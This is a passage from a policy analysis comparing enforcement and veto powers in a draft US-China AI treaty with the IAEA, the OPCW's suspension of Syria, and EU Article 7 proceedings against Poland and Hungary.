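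An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members and could admit others. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would do the daily work of tracking chips, checking how their owners use them and policing the research rules. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve surprise inspections and appoint the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. It would make these decisions by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

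Because the two members decide by consensus, either the United States or China could hold up the budget or reject every candidate for Director-General, as a single government can at ITER. Recalling a Director-General would presumably need consensus as well, so a power that had captured the office could keep its ally there until the term ended.

If delay posed a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. This is a sensible way to gain time when a new training method suddenly makes the old limits too generous. But the power covers only these technical rules, so the Director-General could not use it to take away a government's vote or expel its inspectors.

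| Decision | Who takes it | Can the United States or China stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Inspectors from both countries | Yes |
| Change a technical limit for thirty days | Director-General | Unclear, given the general veto over the technical body |
| Keep the change after thirty days | Executive Council | Yes |
| Hold a surprise inspection | Executive Council | Yes |
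| Find that a state has broken the treaty | Executive Council | Yes |
| Amend the treaty | Executive Council | Yes |
| Take forcible "Protective Actions" | Any party, acting alone | No, though the Council reviews them |

The veto over training runs favours safety. Inspectors from both countries must be at the site and approve the run in writing, so if they disagree, the run doesn't start. But disagreement over a surprise inspection protects the suspect, because the inspection can't go ahead.

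Countries outside the Executive Council would have no vote on any of this. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would bind them as soon as the Council's members agreed on it. They would also have no equivalent of the UN General Assembly, where African governments led the successful effort to bar South Africa from participating in 1974.

### If a veto-holder broke the treaty

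Suppose American intelligence finds signs of a banned training run at a secret site in China. (The countries could just as well be reversed.) Under Article XI of the draft, the United States would notify China, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unconvincing, the United States could ask for an inspection.

Once the Council had called for an inspection, an ordinary member would have to open the site within 24 hours. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search anyone who left. But the Council would need China's consent to inspect China, declare a breach, demand that China give up its chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Article XI does not list suspension, expulsion or loss of the vote among the possible responses, and China could veto those too.

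The violation could still come to light despite the veto. Each of the two powers would check compliance through its own programme, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. The draft also forbids members to interfere with one another's satellites and other means of surveillance, and it protects whistleblowers. The United States might therefore have good evidence but no way to make the institution act on it.

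It could still act alone. The draft expects governments to try milder measures before using force, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency. An appeal to the Security Council would do little against China or the United States, since both have a veto there as well. The International Atomic Energy Agency faces the same obstacle when it refers a nuclear breach to the Council.

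Article XII, on Protective Actions, comes next. Any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would not need the Council's permission, but the action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the state would have to explain it in public and stop once the threat had gone. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the Council could veto a finding that it had gone too far.

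Scher and colleagues give precedents for this, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. But unlike the United States and China, neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, and a promise not to retaliate would do little to restrain a government whose data centres had been attacked. The draft's main remedy against a veto-holder is therefore the one the other veto-holder would be most afraid to use. The threat may still deter a violation, because the violator would also be taking an enormous risk. But it is poorly suited to small breaches, such as an undeclared cluster of a few dozen chips, and a determined cheat could start with those.

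A veto-holder could also leave, because Article XV lets any party withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During the notice period, the state would have to destroy its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or place them under Council-approved control, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. These terms would prevent a departing state from keeping the means to carry on alone, a problem that CERN's rules don't address. But Article XV doesn't remove the state from the Council during the notice period, so the state could veto arrangements for taking control of its own equipment.

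It might also refuse to comply. Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

### Whether to give the strongest states a veto

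Scher and colleagues defend the Council's design mainly by arguing that no agreement would work without both the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Both governments would have to trust the institution with their security, and a government that feared being outvoted might never sign. The great powers made much the same argument when they negotiated the UN Charter in 1945. Smaller states disliked the veto but accepted it because the alternative was an organisation without the countries that could start or stop a world war.

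The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, shows the danger of losing those countries. The United States never joined. In 1939 the League expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland, under a rule that gave the accused member no vote. The expulsion did not stop the war, and the League was already so weak that losing a great power made little difference. The UN veto has spared powerful members from having to choose between accepting a penalty and leaving, though it alone does not explain why the UN has lasted longer.

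Vetoes would also protect the United States and China from each other. Under the draft, a member could face up to twenty surprise inspections a year. Some might take place at military data centres, where an inspector could learn things unrelated to AI. Neither country would be likely to let the other order such visits whenever it liked. Scher and colleagues add that requiring consensus makes it harder to relax the limits under short-term pressure, and that the veto guards against overzealous officials imposing needless restrictions.

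However, a permanent member can use its veto to protect its allies as well as itself. In 1974, three permanent members vetoed a resolution to expel South Africa from the UN. Under the draft, the United States could block an inspection of an ally's data centre, and China could do the same for one of its partners. The members most exposed to penalties would be those without a powerful ally, which are also the least likely to have the money and chips to build superintelligence.

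Requiring consensus can also do harm when AI changes quickly. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If the research ban failed to slow that trend, after two years a run at the legal limit of 10^24 operations would achieve what had taken 9 × 10^24 when the treaty began. To stay equally strict, the limit would have to fall to roughly a ninth of its original level. The Director-General could lower it that far for thirty days, after which either power could let the old limit return.

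It is plausible, but not certain, that the strongest states would stay out of an institution that gave them no veto. The United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and neither can veto the decisions of its executive council. They had less to lose there, since neither expected chemical weapons to decide its place in the world, whereas both may expect AI to do so. Still, their membership suggests that a powerful state will sometimes accept inspectors it cannot turn away, and that the founders should ask for this before giving up on it.

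One compromise would keep the veto for amendments and for any loosening of the limits, but remove it in a state's own case. This is awkward while the Council has only two members, because the accused state's main rival would decide alone. On a Council of five, the other four could decide by three votes to one, so the accused would need two allies to block a decision against it. Adding three members would help only if they had no vetoes. If each had the same rights as the first two, five governments could block an inspection instead of two.

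If the United States and China insisted on keeping their vetoes, the drafters could still change what happens when the two countries disagree. Under the draft, training runs cannot start unless both approve. Inspections could instead go ahead unless both objected, with the limit of twenty a year to discourage abuse. Neither country could then block an inspection of itself or an ally by voting alone, although it could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

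## Inspection agencies: the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation

The IAEA's inspectors check that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its members have destroyed their chemical arms and are not making new ones. No member has a veto in either body. Both agencies can suspend a member's rights but cannot expel it. Their weakness is that inspectors need a government's permission to enter its country, and a government the agency has just punished may refuse.

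### What the IAEA can do to a member

Every IAEA member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. A 35-seat Board of Governors makes most decisions between meetings. The outgoing Board fills 13 seats with the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the Conference elects the other 22. The leading nuclear states are therefore sure of a seat, but each has only one vote on the Board.

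Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that there has been a breach, it tells the state to remedy it at once, and it must report the breach to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not act within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance from the agency or from other members. It can also demand the return of materials and equipment.

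Article XIX of the IAEA Statute allows the General Conference to suspend a member that has "persistently violated" the Statute or its agreements with the agency. The UN Charter uses the same phrase for expulsion, which any permanent member of the Security Council can block by vetoing the recommendation. No member has such a veto at the IAEA.

| Measure | Who decides | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
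| Find a breach and report it to the Security Council | Board | Majority of those present and voting |
| Cut off assistance and demand equipment back | Board | Majority of those present and voting |
| Suspend a member's rights | General Conference, if the Board recommends it | Two-thirds of those present and voting |
| Take away the vote for two years' unpaid dues | Nobody, because the loss is automatic | None |

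These thresholds are low. If 20 of the 35 governments on the Board abstained, eight votes to seven would be enough to find a state in breach. Attaching consequences to the finding is harder. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but a permanent member can veto them, and many states receive so little help from the agency that losing it would hardly affect them.

A member can also leave the IAEA easily, by writing to the United States, the depositary of the Statute. The Statute sets no notice period, whereas a member leaving CERN must stay for at least a year after giving notice. But leaving the IAEA does not in itself end a state's duty to admit inspectors, because that duty usually comes from a separate agreement signed under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

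### North Korea leaves

North Korea was the first state to test this arrangement. In 1992, inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, and the results suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to see two waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in breach a few weeks later and reported it to the Security Council.

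North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before the three months' notice ran out. A year later the Board cut off most technical assistance to North Korea, which left the IAEA within days. The agency maintained that it still had inspection rights because they came from the NPT agreement. North Korea disagreed, and the agency could not force it to admit inspectors.

Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for another eight years under an October 1994 deal with the United States. North Korea froze its reactor in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power stations, and the inspectors monitored the freeze. When the deal collapsed in late 2002, North Korea expelled them. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

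The agency provided little that it could withhold from North Korea, and threatening to withhold it did not get inspectors into the waste sites. Fuel and the prospect of electricity secured more access than any penalty did, but only at the sites the deal covered. North Korea also showed that a state can exploit a notice period by suspending its withdrawal a day before it takes effect, leaving only one day to serve if it later decides to leave. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring a state that cancels its withdrawal to serve the full notice period if it tries to leave again.

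### Israel's credentials and the American walkout

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that the IAEA inspected. Critics in the General Conference would have had trouble suspending Israel under Article XIX of the IAEA Statute. They needed the Board's recommendation and two-thirds of the votes, and they would have had to argue that a bombing raid was a persistent violation of the Statute.

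In September 1982 the Conference instead rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, much as the UN General Assembly had rejected South Africa's. A simple majority was enough, because the Statute does not list credentials among the matters that need a two-thirds majority. Israel remained a member but lost its place at that meeting.

The United States walked out and suspended its participation in the IAEA. It returned in 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel kept its full rights. The United States had kept its seat in the UN General Assembly after South Africa was excluded. It was the largest contributor to the IAEA's budget, so a long absence could have severely disrupted inspections in countries uninvolved in the dispute.

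An agency that punishes a small state can therefore lose the support of a large one. The risk would be even greater for an AI agency if the offended ally also supplied its members with chips. The agency's founders could at least require the same majority to reject a member's credentials as to suspend it, whenever no rival government claims the seat. That would stop a bare majority from using a credentials vote to avoid the suspension rules, but it would also remove the method that African governments used against South Africa.

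### Iran after June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement because, since 2019, it had repeatedly failed to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The Director General replied that a state cannot suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances. These dates come from the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

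In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities. On 20 November the IAEA's Board asked for regular reports on Iran's enriched uranium and the centrifuges that produce it. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

War broke out again on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear sites. In June the Board approved an American-backed resolution demanding access and an account of the remaining uranium, according to Israel National News' *IAEA board approves resolution demanding access to Iranian nuclear facilities* (2026). In September it referred the breach to the Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Iranian state television's *Iran slams IAEA resolution, warns it facilitates ‘ultimate collapse’ of non-proliferation regime* (PressTV, 2026) reported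 that Tehran blamed the standoff on the United States and Israel and their wars against Iran.

Article XII.C obliges the Board to report a breach to the Security Council but sets no deadline, and here the Board took fifteen months. The delay presumably left time to negotiate over access, and the Cairo agreement was reached during it. The delay also let a state in breach avoid the next formal step for that long.

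IAEA inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the first strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, while a bomb needs around 90 percent. The agency no longer knows what has happened to this stock. In November it reported that it could not rule out diversion and suggested that Iran let inspectors back in gradually.

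The Board's finding alone does not explain the loss of access. The bombing started a day later and gave Iran a strong reason to hide what it had left, since any location it disclosed might become a target. The agency itself also chose to withdraw its inspectors the first time. The end of the Cairo agreement is better evidence that a penalty can lead a state to cut off access, because Iran cancelled the agreement on the day of a Board resolution, though it was also responding to the war.

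### Syria loses its vote

The OPCW's dispute with Syria is a clearer test, because the agency formally suspended Syria and later lifted the suspension. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and agreed to give up its arsenal, but its air force kept using chemical weapons in the civil war. A joint UN-OPCW inquiry blamed government forces for several attacks, but it ended after Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate in November 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to set up their own investigation team, which a Security Council veto could not shut down.

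In April 2020 the team reported on three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on two days and chlorine on a hospital on another. At least 106 people suffered injuries or other effects. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members, gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

1. declare the places where it had made and stored the weapons used in those attacks;
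2. declare any other chemical weapons it still had;
3. resolve the gaps in its original declaration.

Syria did none of them. The ultimatum mattered legally because the OPCW can suspend a state only if that state has failed to carry out such a request in time. *Article XII*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains this rule and also allows the members' annual Conference to recommend joint measures against the state and take grave cases to the UN. A member "cannot be deprived of its OPCW membership", according to Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights*.

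France led the motion for suspension, with the backing of 46 states. The Conference adopted it on 21 April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Adoption required two-thirds of those present and voting, or 68 votes. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that the suspension was the first such penalty since the OPCW began work in 1997.

*Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis of the vote on the specialist blog The Trench, also counts the governments that took no part. Fourteen states had registered but were absent or had lost their vote over unpaid dues, and 43 had not registered. Under CERN's rule of two-thirds of all members, the motion would have needed 129 of 193 votes and would have failed even if all 34 abstaining governments had supported it. In a body this large, many states stay away for reasons unrelated to the accused state.

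To block the decision, Syria's allies would have needed 29 of the 34 abstaining governments to vote no. They were losing votes instead, as eight governments that had opposed the investigation team in 2018, including India and South Africa, abstained in 2021. In a statement the OPCW published the following year, the Russian Federation (2022) called the vote "truly a black day in the history" of the organisation.

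The OPCW's 2021 decision, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, took away Syria's right to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office. Syria kept all its duties, including declaring and destroying its weapons and admitting inspectors. Its diplomats could still attend meetings and submit papers.

### What Syria did next

*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the purpose of OPCW sanctions as restoring compliance as soon as possible. By that measure, Syria's suspension failed for as long as Bashar al-Assad's government lasted. The OPCW team responsible for Syria's declaration had already held 24 rounds of consultations with Syrian officials. In September 2021, the OPCW (2021) reported that it had been trying to arrange a 25th since 30 April, nine days after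 the suspension vote.

That October, Syria refused a visa to one of the experts, and the OPCW would not send the team without all its members, according to the United Nations. The UN also recorded that the Syrian foreign minister later made excluding the team's lead expert a condition for talks. The round took place from 30 October to 5 November 2023, two and a half years late. All the experts attended, so the OPCW had kept its right to choose its own inspectors.

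The timing suggests that suspending Syria's vote made access worse and probably slowed the agency's work, which was already going badly. Syria had been obstructing the agency for years before the suspension. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025), its head described "11 years of obstruction" in total. The pandemic also disrupted some inspections. The agency had raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration since 2014, and only seven had been resolved when Assad fell, according to the OPCW (2025).

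Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the country to inspectors, who expected to visit more than a hundred sites. A team discovered undeclared weapons in May 2026, and in June Syria expanded its declaration to include a production facility, an ingredient for nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. The UN's disarmament chief described these steps to the Security Council in September (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Syria's delegate told the same meeting that Israeli attacks had at times halted the work.

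By then Syria had its rights back. The 2021 decision had promised to restore them once the Director-General confirmed that Syria had met all three demands. That condition proved too strict for a cooperative government that lacked a full record of what its predecessor had hidden. The Conference therefore let the Executive Council restore the rights on the basis of progress. Its decision, the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), states that it "does not create any precedent".

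The Council used this power on 9 July 2026. Sixty-seven states sponsored the decision, and the Council adopted it by consensus, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to DW. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* points out that 19 of the 26 problems were still open at the end of June, and stresses that Syria's duties and the criminal investigations continue.

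### Punishing a state without losing sight of it

An agency most needs access to the country it suspects. If it punishes that country, the government may shut the inspectors out, and the agency will know less about the danger. If it holds back to protect its access, every other member learns that obstruction works. This dilemma led to both the IAEA Board's fifteen months of hesitation over Iran and the OPCW's long wait for a visa.

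The usual reply is that inspection gives other governments time to react, which makes it worth having even if it doesn't stop a determined cheat. A state that wants a bomb must produce or divert nuclear material, enrich it or extract plutonium, and build a device, and inspectors have a chance to notice at each stage. Expelling the inspectors is itself a warning, and North Korea expelled them nearly four years before its first nuclear test.

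The reply is correct but incomplete, because the other governments still have to use the time that a warning gives them. They had known of the gap in North Korea's plutonium accounts since 1992, and it built weapons anyway. A warning can also be ambiguous. Iran might be keeping inspectors away from its uranium because it is building a bomb, or because it expects another air raid. The agency's earlier measurements show how much material governments should worry about, but not which explanation is right.

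Agencies can ease the dilemma by choosing penalties that do not require the accused state to admit anyone and that leave it something to gain by cooperating. Syria's suspension met both conditions in principle, since it removed only the rights to vote and hold office. But Assad's government valued those rights so little that it made no serious effort to win them back. Assistance gives an agency more leverage, especially if the state receives it in instalments and must admit inspectors before each one. The American deal with North Korea worked roughly like this while it lasted.

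### An "IAEA for AI"

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats chips as the equivalent of nuclear assistance. He proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes. It would begin by testing models, then agree on common safeguards and check whether governments enforce them, and only later try inspecting data centres. Like the IAEA, it would promote research and share the technology's benefits.

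A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give the agency a way to penalise countries. They could not import the most advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified their rules for AI developers. Belfield thinks this could work better than nuclear export controls because AI chips have fewer suppliers. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

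Losing access to new chips would hurt an ambitious AI programme far more than losing technical aid hurt North Korea, and the other members could cut off the supply without entering the country. But a complete ban would recreate the dilemma, because the state would keep the chips it already had, which might run for years, and would have no further reason to let inspectors in to count them.

Chip exports would be well suited to instalments. The exporting countries could license six months of deliveries at a time, and only after inspectors had completed the previous round of visits. A government that refused inspectors would lose its next shipment without a vote, and would get it back by letting them in again. Iran's case shows that the rule would need an exception. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors because of the bombing, so an automatic penalty would have punished Iran for being attacked. The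 deadline for completing visits should be suspended if the inspection agency withdraws its own staff.

A more serious problem is that the IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to states that have promised not to build a bomb, while an AI agency would have to start with the leading developers, which are mostly in the United States and China. The NPT allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, the same five that have Security Council vetoes, and they choose which of their civilian sites to open to the IAEA. The chemical weapons treaty is the better model here because it imposes the same ban on all its members.

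Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult". They think rival powers may still share an interest in the safety of advanced systems, and that a regime aimed at competition between smaller states may be feasible. A chip ban would fit such a regime because it could restrain a country that imports its chips, though it would do little to a country whose own companies control the supply.

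Warning time would also be shorter. Belfield notes that the most capable models take months to train and use much of a company's computing power. If inspectors lost access when a forbidden run began, other governments might have a few months to respond. The IAEA's Board needed longer than that to refer Iran to the Security Council. An AI agency would have to decide in advance what happens if a state refuses access, because it would not have time to negotiate each step afterwards.

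Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less effective if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of chips, for example because they had found better algorithms or could spread training over many sites. An agency built to watch the largest data centres would then be watching the wrong places. A stolen model would create this problem even sooner, because the thief would not have to train it.

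### Searching for a copied model

A government declares to the IAEA how much uranium or plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal the containers, install cameras and return later to check. If what they find does not match the declaration, the government has to explain the difference. Even material that a state never declared leaves chemical traces, which is how the agency caught North Korea.

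An audit of this kind would not reveal that a model had been copied, because nothing would be missing. Inspectors would have to catch the copy as it was being taken out or find someone using it.

The agency may be able to detect a model being copied out of a data centre that it monitors closely. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would fill a two-terabyte file. Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, the file would take about 27 minutes to transfer. If the site limited all outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second, the transfer would take more than 18 days, and inspectors could look for unexplained traffic in that time. The limit would be practical only if users exchanged mostly text with the model. It would not stop an engineer from carrying out a pocket-sized drive, so the site would also need searches and locked equipment.

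Finding a copy in use would be harder. Belfield describes a proposal in which auditors send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditors learn nothing else about its work. This could expose a large secret training run on chips the agency knows about, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and a government could use unregistered ones. If the government offered the model to the public, the original developers might recognise it, but they could not if its army or intelligence service kept the model to itself.

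The agency could also become a source of leaks. Belfield expects that independent testers will need special access to models and might need the weights themselves. The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or take instructions from governments, and forbids members to pressure them. An AI agency would need the same rules, but they would not stop an inspector who was secretly working for a member state. Testing each model inside the developer's own data centre would be safer, because inspectors would never hold a copy.

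If the agency caught a state with stolen weights, it would have to decide what the state must do to regain its rights. It could not sensibly demand proof that every copy was gone. The OPCW set Syria a less demanding condition and still had to relax it, even though bombs and nerve agents are easier to find than files. The agency could instead set conditions that inspectors can check, such as access to named data centres, a register of chips, interviews with the engineers involved and a year of inspections without obstruction. The state might still have a hidden copy when it regained its vote, so the other members might wait much longer before giving it access to their newest model.

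## The European Union's Article 7 and a proposed European AI laboratory

Like the IAEA and the OPCW, the European Union (EU) can suspend a member's rights but cannot expel it. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets the other governments suspend the vote of a member that breaches the Union's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law. EU institutions have opened the procedure against Poland and Hungary, but neither lost its vote. The EU made more progress by withholding money, which requires fewer votes. A Brussels think tank has proposed a "CERN for AI" as an EU body, so its members could face some of the same courts and budget rules.

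### Three steps to losing a vote

A third of the member states, the European Parliament or the European Commission (the EU's executive) can start the Article 7 procedure. National ministers, meeting as the Council, hear the accused government and can then declare a "clear risk of a serious breach", which is only a warning. Next, the heads of state and government, meeting as the European Council, can find that a serious and persistent breach exists. After that finding, the ministers can suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote. Parliament must approve both the warning and the finding by two-thirds of the votes cast.

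The accused state has no vote among the governments at any stage of the Article 7 process, so only the other 26 of the 27 members can vote. It does vote on freezing EU money, under the rule in the last row of the table.

| Decision | Votes needed | Governments needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a clear risk | 21 of 26 | 6 |
| Finding of a serious and persistent breach | no vote against among the 26 | 1 |
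| Suspension of rights | 19 of 26, with 65% of their population | 8, or fewer with over 35% of the population |
| Freezing EU money | 15 of 27, with 65% of the population | 13, or at least 4 with over 35% of the population |

The hardest vote is therefore on whether the state has done wrong. Once the leaders agree that it has, a single ally can no longer prevent the penalty. This finding requires unanimity among the other member states, but an abstention does not block it, so a government that wants to protect an ally has to vote against it.

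A suspended state must still obey EU law, and the ministers can restore its rights by the same majority that removed them. A state leaves the EU only by its own decision, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

### How Poland and Hungary protected each other

The Commission opened the first case in December 2017, against Poland, over laws that it thought gave the government control of the courts. Parliament opened the second in September 2018, against Hungary, citing corruption, pressure on judges and the media, and the treatment of minorities and migrants.

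Parliament's motion against Hungary passed only because abstentions were not counted as votes. The result was 448 to 197, with 48 abstentions. The 448 were 69% of those voting for or against, but only 65% if the abstentions counted, which would have fallen short of the required two-thirds. Hungary challenged the result at the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and lost in 2021 because the judges held that an abstention is not a vote cast.

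By then the two governments had promised to protect each other. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said in 2016 that his country would never support sanctions against Poland, and the Polish government made a matching promise in 2018. Since a finding against either country needed the other's consent, neither had much to fear from the last step.

Some lawyers suggested joining the two cases so that neither country could vote on the other. The treaty makes this difficult because it excludes only the state whose case the leaders are deciding. The founders of an AI institution could write a broader rule that bars any member with an open case against it from voting on penalties. But a majority might then open a weak case against a state's ally just to remove the ally's vote, so an independent panel would have to confirm that each case had some substance.

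The promises don't explain why the Council never issued even a warning, because blocking one takes six governments and Poland and Hungary were only two. The ministers held hearings for years without voting on whether a clear risk existed. Perhaps they doubted that they had the 21 votes, or saw little point in a warning that was unlikely to lead to sanctions. The treaty sets no deadline for the vote, so they could keep postponing it. In June 2026, Gândul's *Peter Magyar anunță un acord cu Metsola pentru închiderea procedurii Articolului 7* reported that governments had still not assembled the majority they needed for sanctions.

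Voters ended the standoff in both countries. In Poland, a coalition under Donald Tusk took office in December 2023, and the Commission withdrew its case in May 2024. Hungary had lost its main protector, but Orbán still had the one sympathetic government he needed, because Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, had promised to oppose any such punishment of Hungary.

Orbán lost the April 2026 election after sixteen years in power. His successor, Péter Magyar, soon dropped several of Hungary's vetoes. On 3 June, Hungary ended its two-year veto on Ukraine's EU membership application, according to Brussels Signal's *Hungary lifts veto on Ukraine’s EU accession bid* (2026). Ukrinform's *Hungary lifts block on Ukraine arms reimbursements* reports that Hungary also stopped blocking a fund that repays members for weapons they send to Ukraine.

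The case against Hungary nevertheless remained open in late November 2026. Parliament started the case, so the Commission cannot withdraw it the way it withdrew Poland's. Ending it requires a two-thirds majority, which Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026) puts at 480 of Parliament's 719 members. The European People's Party, which includes Magyar's party, has 184 seats, and the three groups to its right have almost 200. Even if all four groups voted to close the case, they would be nearly 100 votes short.

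The People's Party argues that Hungary no longer breaches the Union's values (EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*). In a debate on 24 November, socialist, liberal and green members replied that it was too early to end the proceedings, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac*, which expected a vote in December. Earlier that month, Hungarian civil society groups had made a similar judgment in HCLU's *Assessment regarding the Article 7 procedure and EU fundamental values* (2026), welcoming important changes but calling them "far from comprehensive". The delay does Hungary little practical harm, since it never lost its vote. If it had, a cooperative government might now be waiting to regain its rights because of what its predecessor did, as Syria's new government had to wait at the OPCW.

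### Freezing the money

In 2020 the EU adopted a regulation that lets it withhold funds when breaches of the rule of law threaten its budget. Poland and Hungary tried to stop it by blocking the EU's seven-year budget, which requires unanimity. They won a delay in applying the regulation while the Court of Justice considered whether it was legal. They argued that it bypassed Article 7, but the Court rejected this in February 2022 because the regulation protects the budget and does not punish breaches of values as such.

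The Commission then proposed withholding about €7.5 billion from Hungary. At the time, Orbán was blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. In December 2022 he dropped both vetoes as the other governments reduced the freeze to about €6.3 billion. Hungary could not veto the freeze, but it could bargain with its vetoes on other matters.

The freeze also stopped Hungarian universities run by "public interest trusts" from taking full part in the student exchange programme Erasmus+ and the research programme Horizon Europe. Orbán's government had used these trusts to gain control of universities, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*. Students and researchers therefore lost opportunities because of a dispute about their government, as Russian physicists did at CERN.

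| Date | What happened to Hungary's EU money |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | The Council freezes about €6.3 billion |
| December 2023 | The Commission releases €10.2 billion that it had withheld under separate rules |
| End of 2024 | About €1 billion of the frozen money lapses for good |
| End of 2025 | Another €1 billion or so lapses |
| October 2026 | The Council releases the remaining €4.2 billion |

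Orbán's government changed its behaviour when passing a specific law would bring in a large payment. In December 2023 it passed a law that Brussels had demanded. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reports that the Commission unblocked the money within hours of being notified that the law had been published. The next day, EU leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine after Orbán left the room instead of using his veto. The Commission denied any link, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether it released the €10.2 billion because of the law or to avoid a veto.

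On corruption, Orbán gave up the money instead. Világgazdaság's *Eldőlt* (2026) quotes the politician Dávid Vitézy as saying that the €2 billion lapsed because the government missed its deadlines for anti-corruption reforms. Orbán saw the freeze as blackmail and had answered it with vetoes. After leaving office, he recommended blocking the next seven-year budget until Hungary received all the money, including what had lapsed. He thought this would have worked by December 2026.

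Orbán had tried something similar in his last months as prime minister, when Hungary held up a €90 billion loan to Ukraine for about two months, until April 2026 (Liboreiro, Euronews, 2026). Each penalty that hurt gave him another reason to obstruct, and he had many opportunities because decisions on budgets and foreign policy required unanimity.

Magyar's government acted much faster. In May 2026 it agreed terms with the Commission for releasing €16.4 billion, and these included 27 especially important reforms and more than 100 others, according to Antena 3. Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports that the government had amended over 100 pieces of legislation by October. It gave an anti-corruption body more powers, tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU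 budget. The Commission concluded in September that the grounds for the freeze were gone, and gave the Council one month to decide (WAM's *European Commission proposes lifting 2022 measures against Hungary* (2026)).

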